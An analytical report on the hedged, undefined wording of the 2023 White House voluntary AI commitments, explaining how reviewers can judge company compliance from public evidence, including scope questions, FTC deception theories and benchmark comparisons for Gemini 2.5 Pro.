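# Hedged wording in the 2023 White House AI commitments and how to judge compliance from public evidence

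## What the companies promised and what a compliance judgement requires

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight promises about the testing, security and public reporting of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Sixteen companies made them to President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The promises fill about three pages. Much of the wording is hedged, many terms are undefined, and the White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises. Anyone judging compliance has to rely on public evidence, most of which the companies wrote themselves.

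### The eight commitments

The first version of the promises, the July text, appeared on 21 July 2023 as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short form, each company undertook to:

1. test its models for dangerous or harmful behaviour, using both its own staff and outsiders (red-teaming);
2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
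3. invest in protecting its unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report weaknesses in its systems;
5. develop and deploy ways for users to tell that a sound or an image came from AI;
6. report publicly on what its models can do, where they fall short, and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
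8. build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text has a paragraph of detail under each of these headings, and a reviewer spends most of the time on those paragraphs. For instance, the paragraph under the eighth commitment also promises to support the training of students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology, neither of which appears in the heading. The paragraph under the first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures to the public.

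The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Testers give a model inputs designed to draw out behaviour its developer does not want, such as help with making a weapon. The companies that signed the July 2023 commitments promised to give significant attention to five areas in this testing: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the use of tools and the control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

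Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy, including a thief, can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. The third commitment applies to unreleased weights, so a company does not break it by deliberately publishing a model's weights.

A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's published report on a model. In the July 2026 version of its voluntary-commitments page, Anthropic says its cards cover capabilities, known limitations and risks, the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, and training information. The commitments do not use the term "system card". They use "reports" and, under the first commitment, "transparency reports". But the cards' contents overlap so much with the sixth commitment that they are the natural place for a reviewer to start.

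### Who signed what

The companies joined in three rounds. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report of 21 July 2023, names the first seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple was the only company in the third round, which the White House announced on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

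The September companies signed a different text from the July companies. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight headings, word for word, but a different scope clause (the sentence that limits some of the promises to models above a certain level of power) and several added qualifiers (words that limit a promise or leave its extent to the company). Its preamble also has a new sentence saying that companies with different roles in AI development have different responsibilities. A reviewer who wants to hold a company to an exact phrase therefore has to check first that the phrase is in the version that company signed. When the White House announced Apple's signature, it did not specify which version Apple had signed.

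### No monitor, no penalty, no withdrawal

On the day the commitments were announced, O'Brien and Miller wrote that some of them called for outside oversight of AI systems without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. The commitments also set no penalty for companies that broke them. The administration presented the July text as a first step towards binding obligations, and in September 2023 it called the commitments a bridge to government action.

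The law firm Kelley Drye offers one qualification to "no penalty". *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, its commentary on the July announcement, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could enforce the pledges anyway. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, and it has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. State authorities have nearly identical powers. Kelley Drye conceded that the commitments leave room for interpretation, but replied that the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording does not necessarily protect a company.

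The argument is sound but narrower than the title suggests. The privacy schemes in those earlier cases had their own written requirements, which the FTC could use to show that a claim was false. Most of the AI commitments lack such definite requirements; Kelley Drye identified testing and public reporting as the promises that were immediately actionable. A deception case also depends on whether consumers were misled, so even a successful one might not settle what a particular clause required of the company.

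The companies' commitments did not lapse when President Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Biden had signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and the White House described it as building on the companies' promises. The revoking order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025), lists many executive orders and presidential memoranda, but not the company commitments. It also required officials to review government actions taken under the listed orders, but a company's promise is not a government action, and fifteen of the sixteen companies had signed before Executive Order 14110 existed. Wang and colleagues likewise concluded that the rescission had not undone the commitments.

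Both texts contain a closing condition. The companies intended their promises to stay in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. When the promises end therefore depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as substantially the same.

A newer White House agreement is easy to confuse with the 2023 one. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that on 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company is to engage an independent external auditor. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, listed the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and noted that the White House had announced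 no means of enforcement. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The auditors are to assess the companies' new internal controls, not the eight promises from 2023. The accord is also voluntary rather than a regulation, so it does not by itself meet the closing condition.

### What a verdict needs

No official body judges compliance, so an outsider has to supply what the commitments leave out. Wang and colleagues observed that the wording gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. Before saying that a company kept or broke a commitment, a reviewer has to interpret the clause, decide what it covers, set a standard for what is enough, and gather evidence.

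In the fourth commitment, for example, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. Imagine a company whose existing bounty covers its chatbot but pays only for ordinary software flaws, such as an insecure login page. The company would pay nothing to someone who discovered that the chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent.

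Whether that company has kept its promise depends first on which of two defensible readings is used. The words about unsafe behaviour appear only in the half of the sentence about new bounties and prizes, not in the half about existing programmes, so on a literal reading the company has done what it said. If the clause's purpose is given more weight, a bounty that ignores the characteristic failures of AI hardly counts as an AI bounty.

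Before concluding that a company broke its promise, a reviewer also needs to check that the promise covered the system in question. The promise to set up bounties applies to "systems within scope", so if the chatbot's model falls below the threshold in the scope clause, the company may not have promised anything for it.

Even if the system is covered, the commitments set no minimum payment or duration for the programme, and have no rule on whether a company may restrict it to invited researchers. A weekend contest and a permanent programme with large rewards both fit the wording. A reviewer who draws a line between adequate and inadequate programmes should state that the line is their own.

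The last requirement is evidence, which should be easy to find for bounties. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to publicise them, since a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The published rules will normally show which products and which kinds of flaw qualify. Evidence about the third commitment is much harder to find, because a company that describes in detail how it watches for disloyal employees also helps them avoid detection.

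Two reviewers can disagree on any one of these points and agree on the rest. It helps to identify the point in dispute, because a new document will settle a disagreement about the evidence but will usually not resolve one about how to read the commitment or what standard to apply.

### Three possible findings

Once the four parts are in place, the reviewer can reach one of three findings. The finding is fulfilment if public evidence establishes that the company did what the clause required for everything the clause covered, and breach if public evidence establishes that it did not. If the evidence establishes neither, the finding is undetermined.

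An undetermined finding means that the available evidence does not settle whether the company kept its promise. It does not mean that the company half kept it, since the company may have complied fully or done nothing. The finding can have two causes. Sometimes the facts are hidden, and a leak, a lawsuit or a fuller system card could settle the matter. In other cases the facts are known but the clause can be read in two ways that give opposite answers, as with the imaginary bounty above, and no further disclosure by the company will help.

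Most of the later disputes depend on the distinction between non-disclosure and noncompliance, which arises because some facts are hidden from the public. Non-disclosure means that the public has no evidence that a company did what it promised, while noncompliance means that the company did not do it. A reviewer can observe non-disclosure without knowing whether the company complied. For example, a company that publishes nothing about detecting insider threats might have an excellent programme or none at all, and a reviewer outside the company could not tell which.

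Wang and colleagues stress that, except in the sixth commitment, the companies did not promise to make information about their conduct public. They add that a company may have security reasons for saying little, or may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. They still think companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. That criticism is fair, but non-disclosure should not be recorded as a breach of the third commitment.

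The sixth commitment differs because it promises publication. If a release was covered, a report was due and the company published none, the company broke the commitment, and the public can see that it did. The same applies to the promise under the first commitment to disclose red-teaming procedures, which the companies were to do in the same reports. A missing report does not show whether the company did the testing itself, since it may have tested a model thoroughly and written nothing up.

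The fullest attempt so far to judge all the signatories is a scoring study by Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had disclosed and counting only information gathered by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the search found company documents sufficient to show that it had satisfied that part of the commitment, and 0 if the documents fell short or the search found none. A 0 can therefore stand for a breach or for an undetermined case, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

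## How the qualifiers and undefined terms change what was promised

A reviewer can interpret a hedged phrase by writing out the weakest reading a company could reasonably defend and the strongest reading a critic could reasonably defend. The reviewer then looks for evidence of which reading the company has met. If the company meets the strong reading or fails the weak one, the hedge does not affect the verdict.

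### Weak verbs

In the second commitment of the White House's July text, the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". On a weak reading, they promise only effort, and a company could keep the promise by attending a few meetings about sharing without ever sharing anything. On a strong reading, the effort must be sustained and have some prospect of success, so a company that had still shared nothing after three years would need a good explanation. A list of forum members doesn't show which of these standards a company has met. A signed agreement giving a government body access to unreleased models, or a record of non-public information being shared, would be much better evidence.

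The phrase "work toward" applies to sharing information both with governments and between companies, but Wang and colleagues judged the two differently. For governments, they used something close to the strong reading and required a sustained way of passing on non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that standard, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. For sharing between companies, they were more lenient and accepted membership of a suitable industry group.

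A later sentence in the same paragraph describes the forum that each company promises to set up or join, which "can facilitate the sharing of information" on new capabilities and threats. The subject of the sentence is the forum, not the companies, and "can" describes an ability, so a company could reasonably say that it promised nothing here. A critic could reply that the heading is about sharing, so the companies must at least have meant to pick a forum capable of it and use it. The forum's rules would show whether it is capable of sharing, but only its records would show whether the companies used it that way. Wang and colleagues turned the sentence into an indicator, which seven of the sixteen companies satisfied. The other nine have a reasonable objection, because the indicator treats a description of a forum as a promise by its members.

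The seventh commitment uses "commit generally to", which is weaker still. "Generally" can mean "in broad terms", which makes the sentence a statement of attitude, or "across the board", which would extend it to every product. Evidence that a company had exempted a product or a country would help in judging compliance only if the second meaning is right. Two law firm summaries handle the word differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* puts it in quotation marks. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) omits it, so the companies "commit to empowering trust and safety teams", which is a firmer promise than the original.

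Some sentences state only what the companies believe, so a company cannot break them. The companies "understand" that robust red-teaming is essential, "recognize" that people should be able to tell when a picture came from AI, and "acknowledge" that users should know a system's limits. These sentences are useful for working out a clause's purpose, but the promises are in the sentences with "will" or "commit to", such as the one in which companies "commit to publish reports".

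### Discretion and the disclosure exception

"As appropriate" occurs twice in the July text. Under the second commitment, companies will "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, as appropriate. Under the fifth, they will work with other companies and standards bodies, as appropriate, on a technical framework for telling AI-made sound and images from those made by people. The phrase covers how much a company does and in what way, as well as when, so it is broader than the common paraphrase "where appropriate", which suggests a choice of occasions.

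On the weak reading, the company alone decides what engagement is appropriate, including with whom and how deeply. It must still engage with someone, because deciding that no engagement was ever appropriate would cancel the words "engage closely". On the strong reading, an outsider can also judge what is appropriate. For example, a company about to release a model with new hacking abilities ought to talk to the government first, whether or not it wants to. The most useful evidence would be a specific request, perhaps from a university or an agency, together with the company's answer and its reasons.

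Under the sixth commitment, a company's report should include the safety evaluations it conducted, with those on dangerous capabilities included "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A company could read this as permission to omit a whole evaluation, on its own judgement, without mentioning that it was done. A critic would read "to the extent" as requiring the company to publish the fact of the test and its general result, and to withhold only details that would help an attacker. A system card that reports a biological-weapons test but withholds the questions meets both readings. A card that doesn't mention such a test meets only the more lenient reading, and only if the test took place. If the company or a competitor has published the same kind of result before, it is harder to argue that publishing would be irresponsible.

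The exception appears in brackets after the safety evaluations and applies only to them. It does not cover the other things a report should contain, which are significant limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. A company therefore cannot use it to omit results on bias. However, adversarial testing for weapons risks can produce results as hazardous as those of any other evaluation, so a sensible reader would probably extend the exception to them as well.

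Wang and colleagues gave credit for reporting safety evaluations only if the evaluations addressed severe risks, such as child safety or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia all published safety results but scored 0 because none of the results covered those weapons. The exception for results too dangerous to publish applies to this area, so a company that scored 0 may have run the tests and withheld the results.

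### Standards without a measure

Other hedges are adjectives and adverbs. They look demanding, but the reader has to supply the scale.

| Words in the July text | Weakest reasonable reading | Strongest reasonable reading | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "significant attention" to five risk areas | Some testing in every area | Expert testing in every area, in proportion to the possible harm | A system card that gives testers, time and methods for each area |
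| "robust insider threat detection program" | The monitoring the company already uses for its trade secrets | Monitoring that would catch a determined and skilled employee | Internal policies; the result of a simulated theft |
| "appropriately secure environment" for weights | Ordinary good cloud security with access controls | Security that matches the attackers likely to want the weights, including states | The company's list of expected attackers; an outside security test |
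| "robust" provenance or watermarking | A label that survives normal use | A mark that survives cropping, compression and attempts to remove it | Published removal tests |

The insider-threat clause is the only one of these that gives a standard for comparison. It says the programme should be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property", so the standard varies by company. A company that protects its trade secrets poorly could meet it by protecting its models equally poorly, unless "robust" sets a separate minimum. Outsiders also cannot make the comparison without knowing how the company protects its other secrets.

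WilmerHale pointed out in 2023 that the red-teaming commitment specifies no common series of tests or benchmarks, and that the watermarking commitment sets no precise standard. Slaughter and May, a British law firm, noted that some commentators were sceptical because the testing commitment does not detail what the tests will look like or who will do them. The full July text is a little more specific. It names five areas, requires both internal and external testing, and mentions "independent domain experts", but it does not specify how many experts there must be, how independent they must be or how long they should have with the model.

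### Alternatives joined by "or"

When a clause offers alternatives, a company that picks one has done what it said, but there is disagreement over whether the chosen option must also serve the clause's purpose. The fifth commitment lets companies use provenance, watermarking or both. Provenance data is a record of origin attached to a file, whereas a watermark is a signal inside the sound or image itself. A screenshot of a picture usually loses the provenance record. On the weak reading, a company that attaches such records has met the commitment. The strong reading requires it to use whatever will let ordinary users recognise its images as AI-made, which is the aim stated in the heading. A record of origin may not be enough for pictures that people mostly share as screenshots. Tests on images after typical sharing would show whether a company's method meets the strong reading.

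Companies can also "establish or join" a forum, and all sixteen met Wang and colleagues' indicator for this by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Compliance with the bounty alternatives is harder to judge, partly because the study scored the two options separately.

The first commitment covers red-teaming of "models or systems", so a company that tested either has followed the wording. A system is the product people use, with its filters and instructions, and the model is the component underneath. Testing only the product can miss what a thief could do with the stolen model. Faults that appear once the model has access to email or a web browser can be missed if the company tests only the model. But in the same paragraph the companies also promise to give significant attention to "system interaction and tool use", which makes it hard to defend a programme that didn't test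 the product.

The companies promised "internal and external" red-teaming, so a company that uses only internal testers, however good they are, has not kept the promise for a model within scope.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the detailed commitment covers audio and visual content but not text, although the White House announcement referred broadly to users knowing when content is AI-generated. A reviewer relying on the announcement could fault a company for failing to label text, which it never promised to do.

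### No deadline, quantity or test of completion

No clause in the July text has a date, and the only numerals are the numbers of the eight commitments and those in model names such as GPT-4. The word "immediately" in the introduction describes when the companies made the commitments and does not set a deadline for fulfilling them. WilmerHale also noted that the sixth commitment does not specify how often companies must release reports or how detailed they must be.

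The missing deadline is an especially serious problem in the fifth commitment, because the duty to mark content applies to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The text sets no date for developing it, so if a company worked on its watermark indefinitely, the duty would never start. The strong reading would imply a reasonable time for development, and evidence that competitors had deployed working watermarks for similar products would help show when that time had passed.

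The commitments also leave out quantities. Companies promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks without naming a budget, a number of staff or anything the research should take priority over. If a company doubled its spending on bias research but increased its spending on larger models tenfold, it could claim to have prioritized the research, and a critic could use the same accounts to argue that it had not.

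The commitments also do not specify when they count as complete. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the commitments do not explicitly state how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could test thoroughly, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking the red-teaming commitment.

The opening page of the July text is much firmer. The White House writes there that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, and that this means making the results of their assessments public, with no exception for sensitive findings. But the eight commitments start only on the next page, so the opening page does not add to them. It is still fair evidence of their purpose, and so a reason to prefer a strong reading in a close case.

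### What the September text added

The White House's September text has no equivalent of that opening page, so the argument from purpose is weaker against the eight companies that signed it. The other differences between the two versions are all in the introductory paragraph, the scope clause and the first two commitments. Commitments three to eight are the same word for word.

The introductory paragraph now describes the subject as "generative AI (foundation) model technology" instead of "AI technology". A foundation model is a large, general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. With this wording, a company can argue that even the clauses that don't mention particular models don't cover its older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection or product recommendation.

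The next addition is the sentence about companies' different roles and responsibilities, which also describes managing the risks under each commitment as "specific to the capabilities of each AI system". Palantir, which mainly builds software on top of other companies' models, could argue from this that it owes little under the commitment on model weights. Wang and colleagues similarly gave Palantir full marks for weight security by default, though they did so because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models, and did not rely on the sentence. The sentence does not assign any responsibility to any role. It supports the claim that a company's duties differ from a developer's, but is not enough to show that the company has no duty.

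In the first commitment, the sentence about the importance of red-teaming has a new phrase, "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The same phrase precedes the sentence about what an information-sharing forum can facilitate. A company might cite it to explain why it did not give outside testers access to a customer's system or did not disclose an attack on a client.

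The reference to laws adds little, because companies have to obey the law anyway. "Contractual obligations" adds more, because a company chooses its contracts and could sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents it from sharing. It is unclear whether "privacy" applies only to "laws", in which case any contract might count, or to the whole list, in which case only contractual terms about privacy do. The phrase has limited force in both places because of its position. In the first commitment it qualifies a belief, not the promise to build a red-teaming programme, and in the second it qualifies a sentence that was hardly a promise. A company that uses the phrase as a defence should at least be able to point to the contract term and show that it tried to work around it, for instance by removing the client's name.

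Outside the scope clause, the most consequential qualifier is "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which limits the eight companies' promise to give significant attention to the five risk areas. This is clearly sensible for Adobe's image generator, which does not need to be tested for the ability to copy itself to another computer. It is risky for a capable text model, because developers often learn what a model can do by testing it. A company that skipped the chemical-weapons tests on the ground that its model knew no chemistry would be assuming what the tests were meant to find out. The evidence to look for is a preliminary test, or at least a written reason, from before the decision to skip.

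Wang and colleagues based their risk-coverage indicator on the July wording of this promise, which lacks the September qualifier, and required companies to cover every listed area. All eight September companies scored 0. The qualifier might not have changed most of these scores, because the study found no relevant evidence or too little detail. Nvidia has stronger grounds to object, because it described its testing and lost the point for insufficient coverage of areas such as weapons and cyber capabilities. Under the text Nvidia signed, Wang and colleagues should first have considered whether those areas were relevant to its model.

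### "Empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children"

Wang and colleagues call the seventh commitment the clearest example of vagueness in the document. Its heading is about research on societal risks, and in its key sentence the companies commit generally to "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy, "protecting children", and working to manage the risks of AI.

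A trust and safety team is the staff who set and enforce rules against abuse of a company's products. The weak reading of "empowering" is that such a team exists and management supports it. The strong reading is that the team has enough people and money to do its work and the authority to delay or change a launch. The word also implies an increase in power, so a team that was already strong in June 2023 and stayed the same has not been empowered in that sense. To choose between these readings, a reviewer would want staff numbers over several years, the team's place in the hierarchy, a written right to stop a release, and ideally an example of the team using that right.

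To pass the study's test, a company had to explicitly name a trust and safety team and give it the resources and authority to monitor and address risks. (The appendix requires both resources and authority, but the main text uses "and/or".) Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches, and Inflection authorised its safety team to block malicious users. OpenAI failed because its Safety and Security Committee was not a trust and safety team, and Cohere, which had a Responsibility Council, failed for a similar reason.

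These results follow the wording of the commitment closely, perhaps too closely. A company does more for safety by giving a veto to a committee with a different name than by having a correctly named team write reports that nobody has to act on. Google's published process shows that its team reviews products before launch, which is good evidence of involvement. But on the strong reading, compliance depends on whether the team can stop a launch, which evidence of review does not establish.

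"Protecting children" is difficult in a different way, because the phrase specifies neither the danger nor the children. Wang and colleagues mention two possibilities: preventing a model from generating sexual images of children, and monitoring how young children use a chatbot. A company could do very well at one and ignore the other. Under the weak reading, any real step against any such harm is enough. The strong reading would cover every foreseeable danger to children from the company's AI products and require test results, age policies and figures on incidents.

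The researchers chose to focus on child sexual abuse material. They looked for partnerships with organisations such as Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against such abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and for products designed to reduce the risk. Eleven of the sixteen companies received the point. Meta was one of them, although the researchers acknowledge that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. They explain that they credited constructive steps even when a company also took counterproductive ones. The source cited for Salesforce is a Thorn document from 2019, four years before the company made its promise.

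Two phrases from the same sentence, both under "commit generally to", got different results: two companies passed on one and eleven on the other. Some of that gap reflects what the companies did. But the researchers required documented power in one case and accepted a partnership in the other, and the numbers might have looked quite different with the standards reversed. The public evidence supports finding that most signatories fulfilled the weak reading of "protecting children", but it probably can't support finding that any of them fulfilled the strong reading.

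In the commitment's heading, the companies promised to prioritise research "on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of the study's four indicators for this commitment directly measures whether they did. Adobe received no credit for its published research on fairness in AI, although that work closely matches the heading, because the researchers did not count fairness research as safety research.

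### The case for hedging, and a reply

There were good reasons for some of the vagueness. In July 2023 nobody had reliable tests for many of the dangers on the list, and the text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Any benchmark named in the commitments would soon have become obsolete. The companies also differed greatly. Wang and colleagues accept that extra security for model weights made little sense for firms that largely do not develop models. Security was another reason to avoid detail.

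Competition law may be another reason the companies were cautious about sharing. Antitrust rules restrict cooperation between rivals, and Ee and O'Brien mention earlier concerns among researchers that this could limit joint work on AI safety. They thought White House support might ease those concerns. They do not claim that antitrust shaped the wording, though a competition lawyer could more easily approve a promise to "work toward" sharing than a promise to share. Kelley Drye gave a less flattering explanation at the time, which was that the companies agreed only to the commitments they wanted to make.

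Wang and colleagues reply that a text can leave the method open and still state the goal and what evidence would be enough to show it was met. The details could go in an appendix to keep the public document readable. This seems right for most of the hedges. "Significant attention" could remain if each company also had to report, for every risk area, who tested, for how long, and what they found or why they skipped it. This requirement would not have prescribed a benchmark or gone out of date. "As appropriate" could remain if each company also published a yearly list of the bodies it had worked with and the requests it had declined.

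Differences between businesses do not require vagueness either. The researchers point to the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations that reflect their different platforms. Security is the strongest reason for withholding details, but it mainly justifies withholding them from the public. A company could still show its insider-threat programme to an auditor under a duty of confidence. None of the reasons explains the lack of dates. A company can promise to publish a first progress report within six months, one of the measures Wang and colleagues suggest, without knowing how the science will develop.

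### Whether a broken promise could count as deception

American consumer law offers another way to interpret the hedges. Davis Wright Tremaine and Kelley Drye both say that, by making the promises public, the companies may have exposed themselves to FTC action under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was actually deceived, and it lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice.

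A specific promise fits this test fairly well. Suppose a company promised to publish a report for a covered release and published nothing. For an express claim like this, the FTC says "the representation itself establishes the meaning", and the missing report shows the claim to be false. An implied claim takes more work, because the agency has to show what message people would take from the whole statement.

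Lawyers disagree about vague promises. The law firm Kelley Drye holds that the overall impression counts for more than careful wording. On that view, a company that tested carelessly could be in trouble even if "robust" has no definition, because the public would have understood that it tested with care. The firm concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have examined the approach less often than one might expect from the number of cases. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, argued in a comment to the FTC that the agency does not police puffery, by which it means claims that nobody can objectively verify. A company could easily defend "protecting children" and "empowering" as puffery, but it would struggle to defend a promise to include AI systems in a bug bounty that way, since anyone can check the programme's rules.

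Both arguments can be right about different clauses. The overall impression can give a vague word meaning when the surrounding statement is about something checkable, such as testing before release. It helps little when consumers would form no definite expectation, which is probably the case for "commit generally to".

Another difficulty is that the companies made these promises at the White House, not in an advertisement. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports the agency's view that firms selling access to AI models must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". On that view the location would not matter, but the FTC would still need to treat a promise to the government and the public as one to customers. The case is easier against companies that repeated the commitments on their own websites, as Kelley Drye notes Microsoft,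 Google and OpenAI did. Materiality also varies by clause. A parent might choose a chatbot because its maker promised to protect children, but probably few subscribers chose one because of its maker's insider-threat programme.

The FTC may not want to bring such a case. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration, according to Reed Smith's *America's AI Action Plan*. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* predicted that straightforward deceptive-marketing cases would continue, and cited one against Workado over accuracy claims for its detector of AI-written text. That case concerned an exact accuracy figure, so it was much simpler than a case about "significant attention" would be.

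The FTC has more recently focused on a different issue. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a proposal of 1 July 2026 on the "suppression of accuracy", which concerns developers who alter a model's outputs in response to state laws. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers say about their products and doubted that the agency had a viable basis for enforcement under the proposal. It reasoned that liability ordinarily requires a material statement or promise likely to mislead, and this reasoning would apply equally to a case about the 2023 commitments.

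The FTC's proposal could even work against the seventh commitment. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, on the FTC's theory, a company might deceive users if it changes outputs in ways they would not expect without adequately disclosing the change. It also warns of uncertainty for firms with internal responsible-AI commitments. A company that adjusted its model to reduce bias, in the spirit of the seventh commitment, would be wise to tell its users.

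## Deciding which releases were covered and when a report was due

A company owes no report on a model that falls outside the scope clause. The clause is best read as applying to any commitment that uses the words "in scope" or "within scope". In both texts it begins "Where commitments mention particular models", which would limit nothing if taken literally, because no commitment mentions a model by name. The five commitments that use the scope wording are those on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, marking AI-made content and public reports. The other three have no such limit, so a company can't answer a complaint about information sharing by pointing out that its models are weak.

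### The industry frontier, in 2023 or on release day

The White House's July text covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". For example, it covers models more powerful than all those already on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

"Current" can refer to the day the companies signed or the day a company releases a model. Under the first reading, the threshold stays at the best models of July 2023. Under the second, a new model is covered only if it beats everything available on its release day.

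Early commentators took the fixed reading, or something close to it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of staff comments from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist wrote that models no more capable than GPT-4 were exempt and that narrow-purpose systems probably were too. But the two readings covered the same models in July 2023, so these comments are weak evidence of how the clause works two years later.

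The list of named models supports the fixed reading, since four products from 2023 are a poor illustration of a frontier that moves every few months. The words "significant" and "major", which limit the releases that need reports and red-teaming, also support it. On the fixed reading, they exclude minor releases that are better than GPT-4, but on the moving reading they would exclude almost nothing, because a model that beats every rival is bound to be significant.

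Ordinary usage supports the moving reading. If a company handbook tells staff to follow the current safety manual, nobody thinks it means the manual in force when the handbook came out. The companies also meant their promises to last for years, and "industry frontier" naturally describes something that moves. The fixed threshold, by contrast, gets easier to pass every year until it excludes hardly any general-purpose model, which is odd for a clause meant to exclude some.

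However, the moving reading makes a company's duties depend on when its rivals release their models. Suppose two companies each finish a model better than anything on sale. If the stronger one comes out on Monday, the weaker one is exempt on Tuesday, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to report. That fits badly with a document meant to make products safe before the public gets them, so the fixed reading is somewhat better. A company could still defend the moving reading in good faith.

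### "Overall more powerful" has no measure

Neither text specifies how to measure a model's power. This rarely matters now on the fixed reading, because the leading models of 2025 were so far ahead of GPT-4. On the moving reading, the choice of measure can determine whether a release was covered.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, shows the difficulty. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, compares the March version with five rival models. Google updated the card on 9 May to add a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which had since come out. The figures below are percentages for single attempts.

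| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Best rival in the April card | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.8 | 14.0 (o3-mini, text questions only) | 17.8 | 20.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.0 | 80.2 (Grok 3) | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 86.5 (o3-mini) | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| MMMU (reasoning about images) | 81.7 | 76.0 (Grok 3) | 79.6 | 82.9 |
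| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 70.4 | 74.1 (o3-mini) | 75.6 | not given |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.8 | 70.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 63.2 | 69.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.9 | 62.5 (GPT-4.5) | 50.8 | 49.4 |

In March, Gemini led on four of these seven tests and trailed on three. Most people would probably call it the most powerful model overall, but a critic who cared mainly about software could disagree. The ranking on a test can also depend on how it is scored. Grok 3's result on AIME 2025 rises from 77.3 to 93.3 per cent, well above Gemini's, when it answers each question 64 times and submits its most common answer.

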